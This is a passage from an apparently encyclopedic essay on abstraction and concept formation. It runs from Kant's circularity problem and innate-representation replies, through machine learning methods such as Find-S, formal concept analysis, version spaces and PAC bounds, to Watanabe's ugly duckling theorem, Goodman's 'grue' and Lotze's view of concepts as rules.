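Merritt replies that Bruno may have good reasons, since the chalk and the balloon might both be pink or have the same rounded shape. Which features stand out depends on what someone wants to understand, and simply being told to sort does not make Alma's answer the right one. This is a good objection to the claim that Alma's sorting is correct, but it does not challenge the claim that children can sort before they have the relevant concept, which is enough to reject the fourth premise. Merritt also considers children's workbooks that ask which item does not belong, without saying in what respect. She answers that someone has already chosen items suitable for comparison, so the exercise may only help children grasp more explicitly a concept they already have in some sense.

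Béatrice Longuenesse instead disputes the third premise's claim that the classing comes before the noticing. As Seixas da Silva explains her interpretation, people compare schemata, the rules by which they take in what they see, rather than finished objects with labelled features. These rules take shape during the comparison. Longuenesse illustrates this with an example from the introduction to Jäsche's *Logic*, in which a man who does not know what houses are for sees one from a distance. He sees the same object as someone who knows it as a dwelling, but he has no rule for which of its marks to keep and which to ignore. As he comes across other things with the same use, he gradually recognises a common rule, and with it the concept *house*.

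The example is more helpful than the trees because use gives the man a reason to attend to doors and not to the colour of the paint. But he must now recognise that several things have the same use, and the objection applies to that recognition too. Longuenesse says that schemata are both the result of comparison and what people compare. Merritt doubts that the account avoids circularity by making the three acts simultaneous, and Seixas da Silva objects that Longuenesse is explaining how people collect marks into a concept, which is a question about content.

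Another defence of Kant distinguishes two kinds of comparison. In the simpler kind, a person takes in some representations together, and her choice of them can be arbitrary. In the fuller kind, she also reflects on whether the combination fits, and goes back and forth between the two steps until a concept emerges. She therefore does not need to choose the spruce, the willow and the linden in advance, because if she began with a spruce, a cow and a church, she could try again. But trial and error requires some way to tell success from failure. For this, the defence relies on Kant's idea of a free agreement between imagination and understanding, a sense of order that does not come from any particular concept. It is hard to say what would count as agreement in a given case, or why it should favour trees over things taller than the observer.

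### What abstraction can start from

Laurence and Margolis give a more general reply, which starts from the question of what a person has in mind before abstraction begins. They consider someone who sees a snowball and acquires the concept *white*, and they examine four possible answers.

If she represents the snowball as a particular thing that is cold, round, solid and white, she already represents whiteness, and the explanation is circular. If she represents it only as *this*, with no features, she has no reason to group one white thing with another. Stringing together *this and this and this* would cover only the things she has met, and would not determine whether they belong together for being white, cold or round.

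Another answer, favoured by the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, is that she represents the snowball's own whiteness, which nothing else can have. This avoids general representations at the start, but she then has to group the snowball's whiteness with that of a sheet of paper. If she does so by representing a similarity that belongs to that pair alone, a third white thing brings further similarities, each belonging to its own pair, and she needs yet more representations to see what these similarities have in common. Laurence and Margolis point out that a metaphysical theory might allow an infinite hierarchy of this sort, but a finite mind cannot contain one.

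Finally, she might have a single unstructured representation of a cold, round, white thing, with no part that stands for white. She would then need a separate representation for each combination of features, and with only a hundred features there are 2<sup>100</sup> combinations, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. Even if she had the right representation, she could not focus on the whiteness alone.

Because of these failures, Laurence and Margolis think that some general representations are innate, which they present as the best explanation rather than a proof. A child might begin with representations of very specific shades and form the broader representation *red* from them by abstraction. The representations of shades are already general, since many things can have exactly the same shade, but none of them is the concept *red*. On this view, a person needs general representations to class things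 together, but she doesn't need the one she is about to learn, so the fourth premise is false for *red* even if it is true for the narrowest shades.

The child still needs a reason to put two shades of red together and leave out a shade of green. Laurence and Margolis discuss W. V. Quine's answer that people are born with a spacing of qualities, a tendency to treat some shades as closer than others. They then learn from feedback where to draw the line, as when adults accept or correct a child's use of a colour word. The innate spacing also helps with Husserl's demand for an identical respect, because a creature that senses crimson as closer to scarlet than to green need not have a concept of the respect in which the two reds are close. But an innate spacing explains only the groupings it favours, and few people would suppose that evolution has supplied one for houses.

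Some empiricists hope to explain concept formation with fewer assumptions. Tillas notes that attending to the white of a single piece of chalk raises no problem about which experiences to compare. The problem returns when a person has to select other experiences from memory, and storing enough of their context to guide the selection might overload her. He proposes that the mind gradually excludes the details of particular instances and keeps the result as a lasting representation, and he gives a major role to the influence of existing knowledge on perception. That influence could explain how someone recognises the hundredth white thing, but it explains less about the second, when the person has hardly any stored knowledge of white. Some unlearned tendency to treat similar things alike seems necessary at that stage.

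One can defend Kant along similar lines. *Kant e la formazione dei concetti* (2012) argues that, for Kant, people can perceive objects without using concepts, so the perceptions they compare need not involve the concepts they are about to form. *Kant and abstractionism about concept formation* defends him against the circularity objection in the case of colours, and against the objection that instances of a colour share no feature because the boundaries between colours are conventional. Both defences depend on a distinction between perceiving a feature and having a concept of it. By Sundström's (2019) test, to have a concept of horses is to be able to think about horses. A baby who looks longer at a new colour has detected a difference, but may not be able to think about colours when none is in view.

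### Do neural networks inherit the problem?

Lopes (2023), in *Can Deep CNNs Avoid Infinite Regress/Circularity in Content Constitution?*, applies Husserl's argument to convolutional networks, which scan an image with many small pattern detectors. Lopes accepts Buckner's claim that these networks carry out the kind of abstraction empiricists described, but argues that if they work as Locke thought minds do, they must fail in the same way his account does.

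Suppose a network has learned from a red square and a green triangle and now receives a red triangle. Lopes argues that the network can treat the new figure as similar to the square in one respect and to the green triangle in another, but can define these respects only by their similarity to earlier similarities. Those similarities depend on still earlier ones, without end. Combining patterns into patterns of patterns in later layers does not help, because similarity does not become identity at any level. The network therefore arrives at something red-like or triangle-like, but never at the concepts *red* and *triangle*.

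Whether this is right depends on how a detector comes to respond to different things in the same way. A single unit is enough to test this. It receives the amounts of red, green and blue in a patch of colour, each between 0 and 1, and responds if their weighted total is above zero. All three weights start at zero. Training adds the patch's three numbers to the corresponding weights when the unit fails to respond to a red patch, and subtracts them when it responds to a patch that is not red.

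The first patch is a bright red, (0.9, 0.2, 0.1). The total is zero, so the unit does not respond, and the weights become 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. The next patch is a green, (0.1, 0.8, 0.2). The total is 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.02 = 0.27, so the unit responds by mistake, and the correction changes the weights to 0.8, −0.6 and −0.1. The third patch is a new, darker red, (0.7, 0.1, 0.1). The total is 0.56 − 0.06 − 0.01 = 0.49, and the unit responds correctly. It still responds to the bright red, with a total of 0.59, and no longer responds to the green.

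The unit responds to both reds because of its weights, and nothing compared the two. It did not store the bright red or measure how far the dark red was from it, and it contains no representation of their likeness. So a trained detector can respond alike to things without representing them as alike, and the regress that Lopes describes does not start. A person can describe the unit as treating the two reds as similar, but the unit works without that description.

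Lopes cites a 2012 paper on image recognition by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton as evidence that similarity defines what a network represents. Near its end, their network produces a list of 4,096 numbers for each image, and the researchers propose that two images are similar for the network if their lists are close together. But they calculated those distances to examine a network they had already trained. The network classifies an image by passing the image's list through further weights, without measuring its distance from any other list.

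Inputs that are merely similar can also lead to identical outputs. Many convolutional networks contain units that pass on the largest of several neighbouring responses. If three neighbouring detectors respond with 0, 0.8 and 0.1 to one image and with 0.8, 0 and 0 to another, such a unit passes on 0.8 both times.

A defender of the circularity objection could say that the example is unfair, because whoever trained the unit had to know which patches were red. That is true, as it is of every network that learns from labels. The teacher has the concept *red* before training begins, though the learner does not. A child who learns colour words from adults is in much the same position, so there is a limit to what we can learn from labelled training about where concepts originally came from. But feedback need not come from someone who has the concept. An animal that falls ill after eating red berries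 is corrected without a teacher.

The unit in the example also needed some sensitivity from the start, since it received separate amounts of red, green and blue. That fits Laurence and Margolis's view that learning has to begin with something general. They concede that their argument does not rule out a purely causal process with no representations in its input, but they find such a process unattractive because nobody has explained how mere contact with the world could produce appropriate general representations. For the unit, a few additions and subtractions provide the explanation.

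Husserl's question about the respect in which things are alike is harder to dismiss. For a blue patch, (0.1, 0.2, 0.9), the total is −0.13, so the unit correctly does not respond. But for a white patch, (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), the total is 0.72 − 0.54 − 0.09 = 0.09, and the unit responds. The weights determine its response to every possible patch, so it tracks something definite other than red. Its training examples did not favor *red* over this other grouping, for which English has no word. More examples would correct the mistake about white, but the unit cannot consider whether white patches ought to count.

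Lopes could therefore drop the regress argument and still object that responding correctly to red things is not the same as having the concept *red*. The unit lacks that concept by Sundström's test, because it cannot think about red or anything else. Lopes emphasises that people combine concepts, use them in inferences and think of an individual as the same over time. A network that identifies photographs of the baseball player Derek Jeter may have a category of similar pictures without any idea that one man appears in all of them. Lopes thinks these human abilities require a language of thought, a system of mental symbols with equivalents of words like "not", "all" and "same". Lopes proposes that statistical learning brings the mind close to a kind such as *triangle*, and that this activates a symbol for the kind itself.

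These are demands on what a finished concept can do. A network that learned to pick out triangles without circularity might still fail to meet them, so failure would not prove that its learning was circular. Lopes acknowledges that theorists could also reject the demands by arguing that excellent recognition is possible without meeting them. The proposed symbols also do not obviously answer Husserl. Something still has to connect the symbol for triangles to triangles rather than to red triangles or drawings on paper, and if the network's learning makes that connection, the choice of respect still depends on the network.

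## Learning by intersection: keeping what all examples share

The circularity objection is that no one can notice what several things share without already having the concept. A computer program avoids this problem if a person lists the relevant features in advance and marks which of them each example has. The program then performs only Locke's operation, comparing the lists and leaving out the differences. This operation is simple enough for mathematicians to prove when it succeeds, and its failures are easy to trace.

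### Deleting what a later example lacks

The table below describes five animals by seven features.

| | feathers | beak | wings | flies | small | swims | fur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sparrow | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | | |
| swan | yes | yes | yes | yes | | yes | |
| penguin | yes | yes | yes | | | yes | |
| bat | | | yes | yes | yes | | yes |
| platypus | | yes | | | | yes | yes |

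The simplest program for learning a concept from such a table is Find-S, which Tom Mitchell presents in *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*, a chapter of his 1997 textbook on machine learning. The version used here starts with all the features of the first example and deletes any that a later example lacks. To learn *bird*, it might start with the sparrow's features: feathers, beak, wings, flies and small. It deletes "small" because the swan is not small, then "flies" because the penguin does not fly. That leaves feathers, beak and wings. An owl has all three, so it counts as a bird, but a bat and a platypus do not.

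Suppose someone labels the bat as a bird by mistake. It has neither feathers nor a beak, so the program keeps only "wings" and now counts an aeroplane as a bird. Later examples cannot correct the error, because the program never restores a feature it has removed. A single wrong label does the same harm however many correct ones there are.

Find-S ignores examples labelled as non-birds. Mitchell proves that this does no harm if all the labels are correct and some list of the given features defines the concept. Every bird has every feature in the true definition, so Find-S never deletes any of those features. Its list therefore contains the whole true definition, perhaps with extra conditions, and anything that meets the list is a bird. The only mistake Find-S can make is to reject a bird. If trained only on the sparrow, the swan and the penguin, it would reject the moa, an extinct bird of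 New Zealand that had no wings.

### Expressions with parts

A list of features can record that Ann admires someone's mother, but not easily that she admires her own. Plotkin (1970), in *A Note on Inductive Generalization*, extended the operation to expressions with internal structure. Suppose the examples are these:

- admires(Ann, mother(Ann))
- admires(Bob, mother(Bob))

Plotkin's algorithm finds a place where the two expressions differ, here Ann opposite Bob. It replaces the pair with a variable, *x*, and uses the same variable wherever Ann is opposite Bob. The result is admires(*x*, mother(*x*)), which means that a person admires his or her own mother. Using a new variable each time would have given admires(*x*, mother(*y*)), which also covers both examples but doesn't require the mother to be the admirer's own.

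This result is the least general generalisation of the examples: every other expression that covers both is at least as general. If we then learn that Carl admires his sister, "mother" and "sister" differ as well, so a variable replaces the whole second part. The generalisation becomes admires(*x*, *y*), which means only that somebody admires somebody.

In Plotkin's opening example, someone reports heating two bits of iron to 419°C and seeing both melt. The algorithm replaces the two bits with a variable and produces the rule that any bit of iron melts when heated to 419°C. Iron melts at about 1,538°C (419°C is close to the melting point of zinc), so the reports must have been wrong. But the algorithm only guarantees that its rule fits the reports it receives.

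Rules that consist of several statements are harder to generalise, because the algorithm has to match each statement in one rule with every statement of the same type in the other. Plotkin points out that two rules with nine statements each, all of the same type, produce a generalisation with at least 81 statements. Many of these may be redundant, and finding the redundant ones can take a lot of computation.

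### Formal concepts

Find-S needs someone to say which animals are birds. In 1982 the mathematician Rudolf Wille proposed what is now called formal concept analysis, a way to find every concept in a table without any labels. A formal concept pairs a set of objects *A* with a set of features *B*, where *B* contains exactly the features that all the objects in *A* share, and *A* contains exactly the objects that have all the features in *B*. *A* is the concept's extension and *B* is its intension, and each determines the other.

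In the table above, the sparrow and the penguin share only feathers, a beak and wings. The swan also has all three, so it joins the set. The three animals still share only those features, so the animals and features together form a formal concept.

One can also start from a feature, such as "flies". The sparrow, the swan and the bat fly, and all three have wings. Nothing else in the table has both features, so these three form a formal concept with the features "wings" and "flies".

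To find the nearest common generalisation of these two concepts, one keeps only the features in both lists, which leaves "wings", and then collects everything that has wings, namely the sparrow, the swan, the penguin and the bat. Ordering all the formal concepts by their extensions produces a lattice of the kind Otsuka uses to reconstruct Porphyry's tree.

The five animals form 32 possible sets, but only 15 are extensions of formal concepts. No formal concept covers the penguin alone, because the swan has every feature in the table that the penguin has. Otsuka makes a related point in reply to the old complaint that abstraction lets people form a concept from any collection. In formal concept analysis, a generalisation must include everything that has the shared features, which rules out many collections. Which collections it rules out depends on the features in the table. Adding "short neck",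 for example, would let the sparrow and the penguin form a concept without the swan.

### Near misses and version spaces

Find-S can ignore non-birds because it only has to find a list that fits, but non-birds help show which shared features matter. Patrick Winston's 1970 doctoral thesis, *Learning Structural Descriptions from Examples*, described programs that learn concepts from scenes made of toy blocks. He later taught the idea in *Lecture 15* on MIT OpenCourseWare. The teacher first shows an arch, which is two upright blocks with a third lying across them, and then a near miss, in which the same uprights no longer support the third block. Since only the support relations have changed, the program marks them as essential. In another near miss the uprights touch, so the program marks touching as forbidden.

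Winston stresses that the program learns something definite from each example, without thousands of trials. But this speed depends on a teacher who already knows what an arch is and changes one relevant thing at a time. A bicycle, for example, would differ from an arch in too many ways for the program to identify which difference mattered.

A learner without such a teacher can keep track of every definition that still fits the examples. Mitchell (1977), in *Version Spaces*, calls this set of definitions the version space, and discusses its use in Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy. After the sparrow, the swan and the penguin, any selection from feathers, beak and wings could define *bird*. That makes eight lists, including the empty one, which accepts everything. Labelling the bat as a non-bird eliminates the empty list and "wings". Labelling the platypus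 as a non-bird eliminates "beak". Five lists remain:

- feathers
- feathers and beak
- feathers and wings
- beak and wings
- feathers, beak and wings

Mitchell's algorithm, candidate elimination, stores only the most specific and the most general lists. The most specific is the one Find-S would give. The most general are "feathers" and "beak and wings". Any list that contains one of these and is contained in the most specific list also fits.

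An owl meets all five definitions, so the learner can call it a bird as confidently as if only one definition remained. A dog meets none. *Pteranodon*, a flying reptile with a beak and wings but no feathers, meets only "beak and wings". Asking about the moa would be more informative, because the moa meets two definitions and fails three, so either answer eliminates at least two. Mitchell compares the ideal strategy to a game of twenty questions in which every question splits the remaining possibilities in half.

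### How many examples are enough

With *n* features to choose from, there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible lists. Suppose that the examples come at random, and independently of one another, from the same source as the cases on which we will later test the program. Suppose also that one of the lists is the true definition and that all the labels are correct. One can then work out how many examples make a bad result unlikely:

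1. Call a list bad if it misclassifies more than a fraction *ε* of the cases from that source.
2. A bad list classifies one random example correctly with a probability below 1 − *ε*. For *m* examples, the probability that it gets them all right is below (1 − *ε*)<sup>*m*</sup>, which is at most e<sup>−*εm*</sup>.
3. There are at most 2<sup>*n*</sup> bad lists, so the probability that any of them fits all the examples is at most 2<sup>*n*</sup>e<sup>−*εm*</sup>.
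4. This probability is no greater than *δ* if *m* is at least (*n* ln 2 + ln(1/*δ*))/*ε*.

Find-S always returns a list that fits all its examples, so the guarantee applies to it. With 10 features, an error of at most 10% and a 95% chance of success, the formula gives (6.93 + 3.00)/0.1, or about 99.3, so 100 examples are enough. The 100 examples include the non-birds that Find-S ignores. With 20 features there are about a thousand times as many lists, but 169 examples are enough.

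Definitions may also require a feature to be absent, as in "feathers and no fur". Each feature can then be required, forbidden or left open, which raises the figure for 10 features from 100 to 140.

This four-step argument works for any learner that fits its examples and chooses from a finite set of definitions. Find-S also benefits from a special property of lists of required features. The overlap between the things with feathers and the things with wings is the things with both, which is again the extension of a list. A class of concepts is closed under intersection if the overlap of any two extensions in the class is also in the class. In a finite class of this kind, if some concept covers all the positive examples, there is one smallest extension that contains them. The closure algorithm returns that extension, and Find-S is a special case of this algorithm.

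Upright rectangles are also closed under intersection. If a learner records the weight and wingspan of several birds as points on a graph, the closure algorithm draws the smallest upright rectangle around them. By contrast, concepts of the form "has at least one of these features" are not closed under intersection. A sparrow fits both "has feathers" and "has wings", but neither concept includes everything in the other, since a bat has wings without feathers and a moa had feathers without wings. The learner has to guess between them and may have to revise its guess later.

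There are infinitely many rectangles, so counting them gives no useful bound. Learning theorists instead use the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a class of concepts can divide into positive and negative in every possible way. For upright rectangles in the plane, the VC dimension is four. Steve Hanneke's *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) proves that, for any class closed under intersection with a finite VC dimension *v*, the closure algorithm needs a number of examples proportional to (*v* + ln(1/*δ*))/*ε*. No algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

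*PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025) considers people who can improve a little to be accepted, such as candidates who study for a hiring test. Someone who just misses the closure algorithm's standard may be able to improve enough to meet it. The algorithm never accepts too much, so anyone who improves enough to meet its standard is qualified. Under a more generous rule, candidates might improve only to a level that is still too low.

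### Gold's limit on positive examples

Locke's child learns what "man" means by hearing people call things "man", and doesn't need to be shown things that are not men. Find-S also learns from positive examples alone, but it can do this only because it chooses from so few definitions. In 1967, E. Mark Gold proved that positive examples alone are not enough to learn some larger classes of concepts.

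In Gold's setting, a learner receives the members of a concept one at a time, possibly with repetitions, and guesses the concept after each one. Every member appears eventually. The learner succeeds if it reaches the right answer and never changes it. Gold showed that no learner can succeed for every concept in a class that contains all finite sets and at least one infinite set.

To see why, suppose the infinite set is the even numbers. A teacher repeats the number 2 until the learner guesses the set {2}, which it must eventually do because 2 might be the only member. The teacher then adds 4 and continues until the learner guesses {2, 4}, then adds 6, and so on. Every even number eventually appears, but the learner changes its mind infinitely often. If it had settled on "all even numbers" at some point, it would have been wrong in the case where the set was just the numbers shown so far.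 Negative examples would solve the problem, because the learner could guess "all even numbers" until it was told that some even number was not a member.

With *n* features, Find-S can make at most *n* deletions, so its list must eventually stop changing. The list never accepts a non-member, and once every member has appeared, it accepts all of them. Find-S therefore learns every concept that such a list can define.

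Johnson (2004) describes how many cognitive scientists have used Gold's theorem to argue for innate knowledge of language. They argue that if nobody tells children which sentences are ungrammatical, something else must stop them from adopting too permissive a grammar, most plausibly an innate ability specific to language. Johnson notes that views differ about what the theorem shows. It does show that learning from positive examples requires some restriction on the candidates, but Find-S has such a restriction without any knowledge of a particular subject. Gold's standard is also very strict, since it requires exact success even when the teacher orders the examples to mislead.

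### Disjunctions and errors

Mitchell gives a simple example of a concept that Find-S cannot learn. His friend Aldo enjoys his favourite water sport when the sky is sunny or cloudy, but not when it is rainy. The learner knows six things about each day, including the sky, the wind and the forecast. It sees one sunny day, one cloudy day and one rainy day that are otherwise identical. The sunny and cloudy days have different skies, so Find-S drops its condition on the sky and accepts the rainy day too. No list of required values can include the first two days and exclude the third. Medin and Schaffer's category A has no feature value common to all its members, so Find-S drops every condition and accepts everything. Many everyday concepts may also lack a common feature.

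A learner that tries to solve this by allowing every possible definition, including any combination of "and", "or" and "not", can no longer generalise. The six attributes allow 96 different days. Lists of required values can define only 973 concepts, while allowing every set of days raises this to 2<sup>96</sup>, or about 8 × 10<sup>28</sup>. For every definition that fits the examples and accepts a particular unseen day, another differs only in rejecting that day. So for each unseen day, exactly half of the definitions that fit the examples accept it, however many examples the learner has seen.

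Mitchell concludes that a learner without prior assumptions has no rational basis for classifying anything new. Candidate elimination assumes that one of its definitions is correct, and it classifies a new case only when all the remaining definitions agree. Find-S also assumes that everything is a non-member unless its examples imply otherwise, so it can classify every case. It rejects the moa because of this extra inductive bias.

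Errors in the labels cause problems for both methods, but only candidate elimination can detect them. Suppose the learner has wrongly accepted a bat as a bird and then sees a second bat with the correct label. Find-S ignores the second bat and keeps using "wings", although this now misclassifies one of its own examples. In candidate elimination, any definition that accepts the first bat also accepts the second, so no definition remains. The empty version space shows that something is wrong, but not whether the cause is a bad label or a concept that no list can define. A wrong label can also eliminate the correct definition long before the version space is empty. According to *Generalizing Version Spaces*, a later paper that partly overcomes this problem, the original method's basic limitation is that it considers only definitions strictly consistent with the data.

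### Who fills in the table

Every result so far depends on a table whose columns a person chose. Without the columns for feathers and beaks, Find-S could not have told birds from bats. Someone also had to judge whether a platypus's bill counts as a beak, which determines whether "beak" can define *bird*. Otsuka describes how early AI researchers ran into this problem when they tried to extract such knowledge from human experts for programs that imitated the experts' decisions. The difficulty was so persistent that it became known as Feigenbaum's bottleneck, after Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of those programs. Even a complete table would not settle which of the shared features count.

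Language models can be used instead of the experts, because they have already learned a great deal about which things have which features. In *From Tokens to Lattices*, Xiong and Staab (2025) extract a table from masked language models, which learn by predicting missing words. They use sentences with two gaps, one for an animal and one for something it can do. The model's probabilities indicate how well each animal goes with each ability. Xiong and Staab combine the results from several such sentences, count every value above a threshold as a "yes", and compute the formal concepts.

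Some of these concepts, such as birds that both swim and hunt, have no common name. The researchers can supply the lists of animals and abilities, or they can write only the sentence with the gaps and let the model generate both lists. But the probabilities partly reflect what people bother to write. Few people write that a sparrow has lungs, so a table made this way could omit features that everybody takes for granted.

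Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, looks inside larger models for the table of which things have which features. Each word has a vector in the model, and for each feature Xiong finds the direction and threshold that best separate words for things with the feature from the rest. A concept defined by several features then corresponds to the region where a vector passes all their thresholds. Xiong also proves that a lattice of concepts exists in this space, but the proof gives little information about language models, because any table of yes-or-no answers produces a lattice, even one filled in at random.

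In experiments, Xiong scored how well the directions recovered the features of things in five areas, using a measure that penalises both false and missed features and has a maximum of 100. Google's Gemma-7B scored 83.2 for animals and 71.4 for events. Random directions scored 45.3 for animals. Xiong then used the features to predict which concepts fall under which others in WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific. The best score was 77.1, for animals in a Llama model. The method usually beat a simpler one based on average vectors, but for plants in a Mistral model it scored 57.1, compared with 60.5 for the simpler method.

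These results are good evidence that the vectors contain much of the information in such a table, but weaker evidence that the models combine concepts as Wille's theory does. To generalise from two concepts, Xiong takes the larger of their values for each feature. Keeping only the features both share would mean taking the smaller. For *dog* and *wolf*, Xiong's method gives sensible generalisations such as *predator*, *animal* and *canine*, but also *pet*, which does not cover wolves.

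The experiments also needed a source of features, so Xiong asked another language model, GPT-4o, to choose the features and decide which things have them, and treated its answers as correct. This means no human expert has to fill in the table of features, but someone still has to check it. Language models learn from much of the same text, so if people often repeat a false belief about an animal, GPT-4o may enter it in the table and the model under test may then confirm it.

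## Which shared features count

Find-S and formal concept analysis keep every feature that their examples share, whether or not it is worth keeping. The German philosopher Hermann Lotze raised this problem for the common-feature account in 1874. Cherries and raw meat are both red, juicy and edible. Someone who drops their differences and keeps those three features has followed the rule, but Lotze thought the result was useless for understanding either food. Formal concept analysis would add everything else that is red, juicy and edible, such as strawberries and tomatoes, without making the group much more useful.

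Anyone can think about red, juicy food, so in the broad sense of the word it is a concept. Lotze's complaint is more convincing as a point about generalisation. Someone who finds a stone in one cherry can expect stones in other cherries, and perhaps in plums, but learns nothing about meat. One can then set out the problem as an argument:

1. Any two things share indefinitely many features.
2. If sharing features were enough to make a group a good basis for generalising, every group would be a good basis.
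3. Some groups, such as cherries and raw meat, are a poor basis.
4. Something other than shared features must therefore distinguish the good groups from the poor ones.

The psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin illustrated the first premise in 1985 with plums and lawnmowers. Both weigh less than 10,000 kilograms and less than 10,001 kilograms, neither can hear well, a person can drop either of them, and the list could be extended forever. Whether two plums share more features than a plum and a lawnmower do therefore depends on which features one counts.

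### The ugly duckling theorem

In 1969 Satosi Watanabe proved that if every possible feature counts equally, any two different objects share as many features as any other two. His proof treats a feature as a predicate, something that is either true or false of each object, and identifies each predicate with the set of objects it is true of. With *n* objects there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> such sets, because each object can be in or out. If two objects share a predicate, both must be in its set. Each of the other *n* − 2 objects can be in or out, so any two different objects share 2<sup>*n*−2</sup> predicates.

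For a cherry, a plum and a steak, one of the eight predicates is true of none of them, three are true of one object each, three are true of two objects each, and one is true of all three. The cherry and the plum share two predicates, the one true of only those two and the one true of all three. The cherry and the steak also share two, as do the plum and the steak. The theorem is named after Hans Christian Andersen's story because, by this count, a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

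Which features are simple depends on the vocabulary one starts with. This is a problem for the reply that "is a cherry or a steak" is not a real feature and that we should count only simple ones. In the table below, a thing is "matched" if it is both red and round, or neither.

| | red | round | matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | yes | yes | yes |
| purple plum | no | yes | no |
| steak | yes | no | no |

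Call a thing "matched" if it is both red and round, or neither. If we count "red" and "round" as the features, the cherry and the plum agree on one and the plum and the steak agree on none. If we count "red" and "matched" instead, the cherry and the plum agree on none, while the plum and the steak agree on one, since neither is matched. "Matched" looks artificial because its definition uses "round", but a person who began with "red" and "matched" could define a round thing as one that is both red and matched, or neither, and would think "round" was the artificial word.

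One way to avoid Watanabe's result is to give simpler predicates more weight. In *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work*, Imafuku (2025) measures simplicity by the length of the computer programs that generate a predicate's set. An adjustable setting, which he compares to temperature, controls how quickly the weight falls as programs get longer. At one extreme only the shortest program matters, and at the other all programs count equally, so everything is equally similar again.

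Suppose that each predicate has one program, and that each extra bit in the program halves the predicate's weight. The program for "all three" takes 2 bits, the one for "cherry or plum" takes 3 and the one for "cherry or steak" takes 6. The predicates that the cherry shares with the plum then have a total weight of 1/4 + 1/8, or about 0.38, while those it shares with the steak have 1/4 + 1/64, or about 0.27. Most people would expect this ranking, but it depends on the programming language. A language with a short command for "cherry or steak" would reverse it. Simplicity also doesn't exclude Lotze's group, because "red, juicy and edible" is a short description.

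### Goodman on similarity and "grue"

In a 1972 essay, the American philosopher Nelson Goodman argued more generally that we learn almost nothing from being told that two things are similar until someone specifies the respect in which they are similar. At an airport, a bystander might group suitcases by colour and shape, a pilot by weight and a passenger by destination. Once the respect is specified, the word "similar" is redundant, since saying that cherries and meat are similar in colour adds nothing to saying that both are red. Giving some features more weight does not solve the problem, because a feature's importance changes with context. If stripes are given enough weight, a zebra is more like a barber's pole than like a horse.

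*Semantic Measures for the Comparison of Units of Language, Concepts or Instances* (2013) draws the milder conclusion that similarity can still explain how people think, provided we treat it as a fact about how things appear to them. That seems right, and it means a theory based on similarity must also explain why people weight features as they do.

Goodman had already shown in the 1950s that the problem affects predictions as well as groupings. He invented the word "grue" for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date, say the start of 2100, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but if all emeralds are grue, those first examined after that date will be blue rather than green.

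Comparing emeralds cannot show which feature counts, because the emeralds examined so far are both green and grue. If a table had a column for each feature, Find-S would keep both and then reject every emerald first examined after 2100, since such an emerald could not be both green and grue. Learning systems sometimes rely on a feature that nobody intended, though usually a less exotic one than grue.

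Most people object that the definition of "grue" (green if examined before 2100 and otherwise blue) mentions a date. Goodman replied with a second word, "bleen", which means blue if examined before 2100 and otherwise green. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before 2100 and otherwise bleen, so for that person the definition of "green" is the one that mentions a date. The philosopher Saul Kripke later raised a related puzzle about which rule a person is following.

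Goodman's solution was entrenchment. People have often used "green" to make predictions and have never used "grue", so Goodman preferred "green". This describes what people do, but long use of a word does not explain why predictions made with it should come true. Entrenchment does not help with the cherries either, since "red", "juicy" and "edible" are all well-established words.

*AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) notes that Mitchell's argument that learners need an inductive bias parallels Goodman's and Hume's reasoning. But the need for some bias does not make any particular bias correct. A learner that classifies new cases wrongly is hardly better than one that leaves them unclassified, and may be worse.

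### Evolved standards, purposes and theories

Quine thought that people's preferences begin with the innate spacing of qualities that Laurence and Margolis discuss. He argued that natural selection explains why this spacing suits the world, since creatures whose sense of similarity led them to bad predictions tended to die before reproducing. This plausibly explains why children don't group things by "matched" or "grue".

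Our innate sense of similarity only partly separates cherries from raw meat. They differ in taste and texture but share a colour, and Quine remarked that colour matters far more to this innate sense than it does in physics. He expected science to correct our innate standards gradually, as it did when people stopped classing whales as fish. Natural selection cannot justify preferring "green" to "grue" either. Before 2100, both words apply to the same emeralds, so ancestors who expected grue emeralds would have survived just as well as those who expected green ones.

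Which features count can also depend on a person's purpose. For someone in a white shirt, red and juicy food is a sensible category, because foods in it, such as cherries and raw meat, can stain. Otsuka discusses healthy food, an example of what Barsalou calls a goal-derived category. Kale and lentils may not look much alike, but a person who knows some nutritional science can describe each food by its amounts of calories, fibre and protein, and count as healthy those foods whose amounts fall within a certain range.

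That example combines a purpose with a theory, and a theory can also explain why Lotze's group is a poor one. Cherries get their red from anthocyanin pigments, and raw meat gets its red from myoglobin, a muscle protein. Because the causes differ, the shared colour gives no reason to expect cherries and meat to have anything else in common. Even the person with the stained shirt needs to tell them apart, because hot water sets the protein in meat juice but helps remove fruit juice.

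Background theory handles the cherry example best of the answers so far. But a theory consists of concepts, such as *protein* and *pigment*, that people must already have formed, so it can explain how an adult selects features for a new concept but not how a child selected them for the first one. Explaining the selection by purposes requires less prior knowledge, since a hungry infant has a purpose before it has any theory. But purposes change too often to explain why most people share a concept like *cherry*.

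### A concept as a rule

Lotze answered that the features in a concept are connected. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of his few formal innovations in logic was to write a concept as a function of its features, S = F(a, b, c), rather than as a sum, S = a + b + c. The function specifies how the features combine, and so how one feature limits the others, whereas a sum only lists them.

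Lotze first redefines abstraction as replacing specific features with variables rather than deleting them. Gold, silver, copper and lead differ in colour, hardness and density. Deleting these differences would remove colour and hardness from the concept of metal, although every metal has some colour and some degree of hardness. Lotze would replace *yellow*, for example, with *coloured in some way*.

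The function then restricts which values can occur together. Otsuka illustrates this with animals, which all have some way of moving, breathing and reproducing. These features depend on one another, so an animal that flies will usually have lungs rather than gills. Someone with this concept of *animal* knows what to ask about an unfamiliar animal and can rule out some answers. A list of constant features would not allow this.

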